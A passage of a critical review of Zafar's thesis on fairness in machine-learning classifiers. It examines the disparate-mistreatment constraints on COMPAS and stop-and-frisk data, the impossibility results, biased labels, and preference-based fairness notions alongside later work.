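If the base rates differ, zero covariance prevents the two means from matching unless both are zero. In the COMPAS data, 48% of Black defendants and 61% of white defendants did not reoffend, so the mean g for white non-reoffenders must be 0.48/0.61, or about 0.78, of the mean for Black non-reoffenders. Even if training met the constraint perfectly, Black defendants who did not reoffend would on average fall further on the wrong side of the boundary than white defendants who did not. For false negatives, the same calculation gives white reoffenders a mean about 1.34 times that of Black reoffenders. Both distortions favour white defendants, as the unconstrained classifier does.

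The simulations in the 2017 paper could not have exposed this, because every simulated group had a base rate of one half, where the old and new formulas agree. On COMPAS, applying the old constraints together left a gap of 11 points in false negative rates, which Zafar and colleagues attributed to the small dataset. The corrected constraints left a gap of 3 points on the same data, so the old formula was probably part of the cause.

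### What the constraints achieved

In simulations, the accuracy lost by correcting gaps in error rates depended on how the errors were distributed. In one simulation, the false positive rate was 0.12 for group 0 and 0.30 for group 1, and the false negative rates were the reverse. The classifier labelled group 1 positive too often and group 0 too rarely, so a single shift in the decision boundary corrected both gaps. Accuracy fell only from 0.79 to 0.76.

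In another simulation, group 0 was harder to classify and had more errors of both kinds. Constraining false negatives alone raised its false positive rate from 0.30 to 0.69. Constraining both rates brought the groups' error rates close together by labelling nearly everyone positive, a form of levelling down that the formula permits. The false positive rates were then 0.80 and 0.85, and accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

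The first real dataset is ProPublica's data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored in 2013 and 2014. Zafar trained his own logistic regression model on 5,278 Black and white defendants rather than testing COMPAS itself. The model used five features, including race, to predict who would reoffend within two years. The second dataset covers New York's stop-and-frisk programme in 2012. Police found no weapon in 97% of roughly 85,000 stops, so he cut the data to 5,832 stops, half of them with a weapon. In this dataset, the positive label means "no weapon", and the favourable decision is to let the person go.

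The table gives the results with constraints on both error rates. Each gap is the Black error rate minus the white error rate. "Thresholds" is Hardt, Price and Srebro's version of group-specific cutoffs.

| Data | Classifier | Accuracy | False positive gap | False negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Unconstrained | 0.664 | 0.18 | −0.29 |
| COMPAS | Constrained, with race | 0.654 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
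| COMPAS | Thresholds | 0.632 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | Constrained, without race | 0.662 | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| Stop-and-frisk | Unconstrained | 0.751 | 0.27 | −0.12 |
| Stop-and-frisk | Constrained, with race | 0.726 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Stop-and-frisk | Thresholds | 0.722 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Stop-and-frisk | Constrained, without race | 0.642 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The unconstrained COMPAS classifier wrongly flagged 35% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 17% of white ones. It missed 32% of Black reoffenders and 61% of white ones. Together with the base rates, these error rates imply that it was wrong about roughly a third of each group overall, so it would have passed a test that compared only overall misclassification rates.

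With race as an input, the constraints nearly closed both gaps and lowered accuracy by only one point. That is a good result, although the original accuracy was modest, given that predicting that nobody reoffends would be right 53% of the time. But a classifier that uses race in its decisions commits disparate treatment, and without race the method failed on COMPAS. Zafar suspects that the four remaining features were too few.

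The solver may also be part of the problem. With a constraint on false positives alone, the classifier without race reduced that gap to 0.06, at an accuracy of 0.603. Adding the second constraint brought the gap back up to 0.16 and the accuracy to 0.662, close to their values without constraints. Any classifier that meets both constraints also meets each one separately, so adding the second should not undo the first. Both can be met, since a classifier that gives everyone the same score satisfies them, though it is useless. These results suggest that at least one run stopped at a poor solution.

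On the stop-and-frisk data the method did work without race, but it cost eight more points of accuracy than with race.

### The rates cannot all be equal

Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg and colleagues, proved that the measures conflict when base rates differ. For a group with base rate p, counting the people in each cell gives

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × (1 − FNR),

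where FDR is the false discovery rate and FNR the false negative rate. In the COMPAS data, p/(1 − p) is 1.10 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white ones. If FDR and FNR are the same in both groups, the false positive rate for Black defendants has to be 1.7 times as high.

Equalising the false positive and false negative rates shifts the disparity to the reliability of the classifier's flags. If those rates were 0.25 and 0.45 in both groups, 29% of the flags for Black defendants would be false alarms, compared with 41% for white defendants, so a judge should trust a flag less when the defendant is white. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same conflict. ProPublica objected to the tool's unequal false positive rates, while Northpointe, the company that made it, pointed to predictions that were about equally reliable for both races.

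*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the two exceptions as equal base rates and a perfect classifier. C3 in the pedestrian example falls under the first because two-thirds of the men and two-thirds of the women carry weapons. All five of its error rates match between the groups. Zafar instead gives the exception as a "dumb" classifier that puts everyone in one class. That doesn't equalize all five rates, because if a classifier labels everyone negative, its false omission rate equals the base rate, which is 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones.

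Equal error rates also conflict with equal acceptance rates when base rates differ. If both groups have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate, their acceptance rates differ by the gap in base rates times (true positive rate − false positive rate). This difference is zero only if the classifier accepts qualified and unqualified people equally often. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) concludes that random selection is the only way to satisfy both criteria, short of removing the social causes of the imbalance in base rates. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite checklist.

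Zafar replies that a decision maker can still look for the best imperfect compromise, and that different settings call for different measures. The proofs don't contradict this, but they do mean that someone has to justify the choice of rate, and that a good result on the chosen rate may hide a bad one on another. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) therefore reports several measures for each of its eight test domains.

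### Good predictions can have unequal error rates

A more fundamental objection is that unequal error rates may not indicate a fault. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that when two groups have different distributions of risk, their error rates will differ even if the classifier estimates every individual's risk correctly. Goel was one of the thesis's four reviewers.

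In an invented example, groups A and B each have 100 defendants. In group A, 50 people have a 60% risk of reoffending and 50 have a 20% risk. In group B, 20 people have a 60% risk and 80 have a 20% risk. A judge who knows these risks detains everyone whose risk is above 50%, regardless of group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would not reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, detained | 20 | 8 |
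| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

The pattern resembles the COMPAS results, even though the judge has treated people with the same risk identically. To raise group B's false positive rate to 33%, the judge would have to detain 20 more people whose risk is only 20%. To lower group A's rate to 11%, the judge would have to release two-thirds of that group's higher-risk people. Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer a single risk threshold for everyone, though they accept exceptions where decisions have wider social effects. A constraint can even harm both groups. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) includes a simulation in which constraining false discovery rates raised them for both groups.

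Zafar concedes the point about base rates. He also cites work he co-wrote, which found that equalising false positive rates can make outcomes less fair between individuals, and leaves the problem for future research. More usefully, he notes that better data can reduce disparities without any constraint. In the invented example, base rates produce the gap only because the predictions are coarse. If the judge could tell which of the 60%-risk people would reoffend, both groups' error rates would fall. The gap still matters to the people in group A whom the judge wrongly detains, but the best remedy is more information about them.

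Later work from Zafar's research group tried to separate the errors that better models could remove from those that they couldn't. Junaid Ali's dissertation, *Designing Fair Decision-Making Systems* (2024, defended March 2025), proposes equalising only the first kind across groups, an idea that first appeared in *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021). The method trains many classifiers that have nearly the same accuracy but disagree with one another as much as possible. Where they all agree, Ali attributes any errors to noise in the data and leaves them alone. Where they disagree, the choice of classifier is somewhat arbitrary, so the method picks one at random for each decision, with probabilities that balance the two groups' error rates in those cases.

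On COMPAS, one version of the method found disagreement about 12% of the defendants. A conventional constrained classifier had nearly equal error rates overall because it offset one disparity with another. Within that 12%, its false positive rate was 83 points higher for white defendants. Ali's method cut the false negative gap in this region from 20 points to 2 but left an 8-point false positive gap in the opposite direction. A more exhaustive version, which found disagreement about half the defendants, reduced both gaps there to 3 points or less. Neither version lowered accuracy noticeably.

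This answers only part of the objection. Ali's chapter on the method doesn't discuss base rates, and the overall gaps on COMPAS remained large, at 20 and 35 points with the first version and 14 and 26 with the second. In the invented example, accurate classifiers would agree about everyone, so the method would leave the rates of 33% and 11% unchanged. In effect, Ali agrees with Corbett-Davies and Goel about the errors that accurate classifiers share, and applies Zafar's measure to the rest.

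It is also uncertain where to draw the line between avoidable and unavoidable errors. Agreement among classifiers shows that errors are unavoidable only if the classifiers are flexible enough, as Ali acknowledges, and the main experiments used linear classifiers with a few features. Errors caused by the lack of a feature that would have helped one group could be mistaken for noise. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (2023) draws a similar line, between discrimination inherent in the data and discrimination that a better choice of model could remove. It finds that existing methods can nearly eliminate the second kind when the distribution of the data is known, so the remaining dispute is about discrimination inherent in the data. *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for such methods, treats the relation between fairness and uncertainty as an open question.

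### Whether the true labels are true

Zafar notes that measuring disparate mistreatment requires labels that record what really happened. He recommends using disparate impact instead where past decisions are unreliable. Neither of his real datasets clearly has such labels.

The COMPAS labels come from criminal records, which miss crimes that never led to an arrest. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offences, especially minor ones such as drug use. If white reoffenders escape arrest more often, the data wrongly label more of them as non-reoffenders. A correct prediction that one of them will reoffend then counts as a false positive. Recorded error rates could therefore be equal across groups even when the real ones differ. Practitioners sometimes predict arrests for violent crime instead, where this bias is probably smaller,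 but that changes which outcome is predicted and doesn't guarantee accurate labels.

A weapon find in the stop-and-frisk data is fairly solid evidence, but the data include only people whom police chose to stop. Police found weapons on 3% of the Black pedestrians they stopped and 15% of the white ones, which suggests that they stopped Black people on weaker grounds. After Zafar balanced the data, 43% of the Black pedestrians and 83% of the white ones had weapons, so a classifier trained on this sample learns that white pedestrians are more likely to be armed.

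The unconstrained classifier would have stopped 19% of unarmed Black pedestrians and 31% of unarmed white ones. With race as an input and both constraints, the gap reversed, and unarmed Black pedestrians became seven points more likely to be stopped than unarmed white ones. By the thesis's measure this is an improvement, because the gap shrank from twelve points to seven. But the programme had stopped Black people on thin evidence, so a remedy should not make unarmed Black pedestrians the group more likely to be stopped. The estimate is also unreliable because the balanced data contain only 160 unarmed white pedestrians.

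Recent evidence from hiring points to the same weakness. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. Standard measures then showed parity, but data from audit studies, which test how employers treat comparable applicants, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

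## Preferred treatment and preferred impact: fairness without equal rates

A classifier can reach equal rates by taking favourable decisions away from one group without giving the other group any more. Zafar's last two measures instead depend on whether a group would do better under a particular alternative. The idea comes from economics rather than law, and Zafar, Valera and colleagues brought it to this field in *From Parity to Preference-based Notions of Fairness in Classification* (2017).

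Preferred treatment adapts envy-freeness, a standard from the theory of fair division. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. The shares can differ, since people want different things. Preferred impact adapts John Nash's bargaining problem of 1950, in which two parties try to agree on how to divide extra resources. If they fail, each gets a fallback allocation, so neither has a reason to accept less. In Zafar's version, the fallback is the outcome of a classifier with equal acceptance rates.

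### The two conditions

Both conditions use group benefit, B_z(θ), which is the share of group z that classifier θ accepts. Zafar assumes that a group collectively prefers whichever classifier accepts more of its members. If the groups have their own classifiers, θ0 and θ1, preferred treatment requires

B0(θ0) ≥ B0(θ1) and B1(θ1) ≥ B1(θ0).

In other words, neither group as a whole would gain by applying as members of the other. Preferred impact requires

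B_z(θ_z) ≥ B_z(θ′_z) for each group z,

where θ′ is the chosen classifier with equal acceptance rates.

Each condition relaxes a parity condition. If both groups share one classifier, the two sides of the preferred treatment condition are identical, so every shared classifier satisfies it. Similarly, θ′ satisfies the preferred impact condition when compared with itself. A wider choice of classifiers can't lower the best achievable accuracy. In theory, then, preferred treatment allows at least as much accuracy as a ban on disparate treatment, and preferred impact allows at least as much as equal rates, provided training finds the best classifier available.

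### Three hundred men and three hundred women

In Zafar's illustration, 100 of 300 men and 200 of 300 women are qualified. There are two features. The first is high only for qualified women, and the second only for qualified men. Unqualified people of both sexes are low on both. He compares three linear classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 0.83 | 0% | 67% |
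| One for everybody, with equal rates | 0.72 | 22% | 22% |
| One for each group | 1.00 | 33% | 67% |

The separate classifiers satisfy preferred treatment because each would reject everyone in the other group, so switching classifiers would take men from 33% to 0% and women from 67% to 0%. They also satisfy preferred impact, since both groups get more than 22%. Zafar calls the middle row a "tragedy of impact parity" because everyone, including the decision maker, does worse there than with separate classifiers.

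The example relies on the shared classifier being a straight line. A single rule that accepts anyone with either feature high would also score 1.00, with the same acceptance rates as the separate classifiers and no disparate treatment. Zafar's lines are also not the best ones, although he describes them as optimal. He spreads people evenly within each quadrant of the diagram, so if the quadrants are equal squares and each feature runs from −1 to 1, a rule that accepts people whose features add up to more than −0.5 scores 0.875 and accepts 37.5% of the men instead of none.

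### Training and results

Zafar again uses a surrogate for the acceptance rate, this time the sum of max(0, score) over a group. Each accepted person adds their distance from the decision boundary to the sum, and rejected people add nothing. Convex-concave programming, which he also used for disparate mistreatment, can handle the resulting constraints.

This sum can rise even when fewer people are accepted, because one high score can offset several negative ones. Suppose the equal-rates classifier gives four members of a group scores of 1, 1, 1 and −1, and a new classifier gives them 4, −1, −1 and −1. The sum rises from 3 to 4, so the new classifier passes, although it accepts one person instead of three. Doubling all of a classifier's weights also doubles the sum without changing any decisions.

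The main simulation had 20,000 people, half of them with positive labels:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Group 0 accepted | Group 1 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, unconstrained | 0.87 | 16% | 85% |
| Shared, equal rates | 0.57 | 51% | 49% |
| Preferred treatment | 0.87 | 20% | 84% |
| Preferred impact | 0.76 | 58% | 86% |
| Both conditions | 0.73 | 58% | 97% |

Preferred treatment barely reduced accuracy because there was little envy to remove. Under the unconstrained classifiers, group 0 would have gained only four points by switching to group 1's classifier. Preferred impact recovered much of the accuracy lost under equal rates, but it created envy, since group 0's classifier would have accepted 96% of group 1. Imposing both conditions removed the envy by accepting almost everyone in group 1. Since only half the people had positive labels, most of the remaining errors must have been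 wrong acceptances, which would cost a lender money in defaults.

Zafar and colleagues then tested these conditions on the COMPAS, Adult and stop-and-frisk data. On all three datasets, at least one group would have gained by switching to the other group's classifier when the classifiers were trained without constraints. Preferred treatment removed this gain at about the same accuracy. Preferred impact was more accurate than equal rates on every dataset, though the improvement was substantial only on stop-and-frisk. With both conditions, the classifier was more accurate than equal rates on COMPAS and stop-and-frisk but slightly less accurate on Adult.

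The Adult result fell short of the theory. A shared classifier with equal rates satisfies both conditions, so the best classifier that satisfies them must be at least as accurate as that one. Zafar suspects that the shortfall came partly from splitting the data, since each group's classifier learns only from that group. Splitting can reduce accuracy when groups are small, but Adult is about eight times the size of either of the other datasets, and its training set had roughly 10,000 women. The solver, which can stop at a poor solution, is at least as likely a cause.

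### The choice of fallback

How demanding preferred impact is depends on the equal-rates classifier used as the baseline. A classifier that rejects everybody has equal rates of zero, so any classifier satisfies the condition against it. One that accepts everybody also has equal rates, but using it as the baseline forces the decision maker to accept everybody. Zafar avoids both extremes by using the most accurate equal-rates classifier that his method finds, but this baseline can still have low acceptance rates. On the Bank data, the method closed the gap between age groups by rejecting more people.

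The choice of fallback matters even in Zafar's own example. Suppose a shared classifier accepts people when the first feature plus twice the second exceeds −0.5. On the same assumptions as before, it accepts 35% of each group and has an accuracy of 0.79, compared with 0.72 for Zafar's equal-rates classifier. With this fallback, the perfectly accurate separate classifiers violate preferred impact, because they accept only 33% of the men. The extra men whom the fallback accepts are unqualified, but they still count toward group benefit.

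The condition also assumes that the number of favourable decisions can vary. If an employer has 60 jobs to fill and the fallback fills all 60, one group can get more only if the other gets less, so preferred impact requires exactly the fallback's equal rates. The condition can allow unequal rates for loans or bail, where the decision maker can grant more, but not for a fixed number of jobs or university places.

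The condition also does not determine how to share the gains above the fallback. In a second simulation, with curved boundaries, the equal-rates classifier accepted 36% of one group and 38% of the other. The preferred impact classifier accepted 36% and 88%, so one group received the whole gain. Nash's solution to the bargaining problem maximises the product of the two parties' gains. That product is zero here, so Nash's solution would have preferred any available outcome in which both groups gained.

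Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) extend the bargaining idea in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. Their fallback is a simple default, such as predicting the average for everyone. A shared predictor covers some fraction of the distance from that default to each group's own best predictor, and they maximise the smallest of these fractions. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, another classic answer to the bargaining problem. In one example, they predicted the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age. An existing method that minimises the largest shortfall from each group's best predictor covered 82% of the distance for non-white workers but left white workers worse off than under the default. Their method covered 57% for both groups. The groups bargain over accuracy rather than favourable decisions, so the method doesn't replace preferred impact where people mainly care about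 being accepted.

### Groups, individuals and "reverse discrimination"

A group can prefer its own classifier even though some of its members would do better under the other one. Zafar gives a variant of the first example in which the separate classifiers make a few errors. The men's classifier accepts 30% of the men and the women's classifier would accept only 10% of them, so men as a group prefer their own, but that 10% includes some men whom the men's classifier rejects.

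Using a separate classifier for each group is disparate treatment under the thesis's formula, since changing only a person's group can change the decision. Zafar argues that preferred treatment still isn't "reverse discrimination", because no group would be better off with another group's classifier. The condition does exclude what people usually mean by that phrase. If both groups are scored the same way but one has a lower cutoff, the other group would gain by switching, as long as any of its members score between the two cutoffs. Preferred treatment therefore rules out most uses of the group-specific thresholds that competed with Zafar's earlier methods.

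A rejected applicant, however, complains as an individual. A rejected man in the variant could show that he would have been accepted as a woman with the same features, which is the usual argument in a disparate treatment case. Men's good average outcomes do not answer his complaint. Zafar reports in a later chapter that US courts would apply strict scrutiny to explicit use of a sensitive feature, even when the aim is to undo historical discrimination. His claim is better read as a moral defence of the policy to each group than as a legal one.

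Zafar leaves a version of preferred treatment for individuals to future work. It would largely bring back the ban on disparate treatment. Suppose a man and a woman have identical features, but the classifier for women accepts her and the classifier for men rejects him. He would do better under her classifier, so the condition fails. The two classifiers could therefore differ only on combinations of features that occur in only one group.

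In *Envy-Free Classification*, Balcan, Dick and colleagues apply envy-freeness to individuals, requiring that no person prefer another's outcome. They call Zafar's group version "fundamentally different" and object that a rule can satisfy group standards and still be plainly unfair to individuals. They accept that their own condition would be unreasonable for loans or bail, because it would give everyone the same chance of the good outcome regardless of their risk of defaulting or reoffending. They intend it for decisions with many possible outcomes, such as which credit card to advertise to whom. Bob may see a card with a worse interest rate than Alice's and not envy her, if his card's rewards suit him better. They also prove that a rule without envy in a sample will have little envy in the wider population, provided the rule comes from a sufficiently simple family. Without that restriction,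 the sample may have to grow exponentially with the number of features.

### Bringing qualification back in

Zafar acknowledges that his measures ignore whether people are qualified. As a partial remedy, the 2017 paper suggests counting favourable decisions only among people who merit them, such as defendants who would not reoffend. Preferred treatment would then mean that each group's deserving members, taken together, would do no better under the other group's classifier. Like disparate mistreatment, this version works only where the labels are trustworthy, and none of the experiments used it.

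For individuals, *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) combines preferences with a measure of how similar two people are for the task. Kim and colleagues imagine a careers fair where three equally qualified students each want to meet a different employer. An older rule, that similar people must receive similar outcomes, would give all three similar chances with each employer, even though everyone could have their first choice. Envy-freeness allows the first choices, but if a much weaker student wants one of the same interviews, it forbids giving that interview only to the stronger student. Kim and colleagues allow a departure from similar treatment when the person concerned prefers it, and they ignore envy between people whose qualifications differ enough. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) proves that the two older rules are connected, since treating similar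 individuals alike rules out envy among people in the same relevant category. All such schemes require agreement on who counts as similar, which is hard to reach.

Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019), in *Fairness without Harm*, avoid that problem by assuming that people want accurate decisions, an assumption that suits medicine, where a false diagnosis benefits nobody. Each group's classifier must make no more errors on that group than the other groups' classifiers would, and no more than a pooled model trained on everyone's data without group membership. The pooled model replaces Zafar's equal-rates fallback. In one example, two groups have opposite patterns, and group A has slightly more data. The pooled model learns A's pattern and misclassifies 33% of A and 67% of B. Forcing equal accuracy makes it misclassify 50% of each group, while separate classifiers misclassify only 33% of each.

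Ustun and colleagues also tested Zafar's training method on Adult, divided into 12 groups by gender, immigration and marital status. They found three statistically significant cases in which a group would have been better off with another model, compared with one for ordinary separate classifiers and none for their own method. Some of the violations under Zafar's method appeared even in the training data. They blame the surrogate, and instead minimise the number of errors directly, which guarantees that no other classifier of the same type does better on a group's training data. Their counts concern accuracy, so they don't measure how often Zafar's classifiers violate his own condition on acceptance rates.

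When the researchers trained separate classifiers by gender alone, some of the 12 smaller groups still preferred another group's classifier. Classifiers that satisfy men and women overall can therefore still harm a smaller group, such as immigrant women. But training one classifier per small group leaves little data for each, so the researchers' method splits a group only if doing so causes no significant harm on held-out data.

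Recent work still focuses on accuracy. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) measures how much each group gains when a model uses group membership, and advises developers to reconsider using group membership if the smallest gain is tiny or negative. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) work with medical images and photographs of faces. They point out that separate classifiers can do worse than a pooled model when groups are alike, because the pooled model learns from more data. Their system therefore uses validation results to choose between the two for each group.

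Cai, Khalili and Zhang (2025), in *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm*, don't use the sensitive feature. They train one model to sort people into groups and another set of models to make predictions for those groups, aiming for each group to do best under its own model. This helps when, for example, hospitals have to remove patients' demographic details before sharing data, and the learned groups can capture differences that race or gender would miss. But the guarantee covers only the groups the model finds, so women could be spread across several of them and still, as a whole, do worse than under a pooled model.
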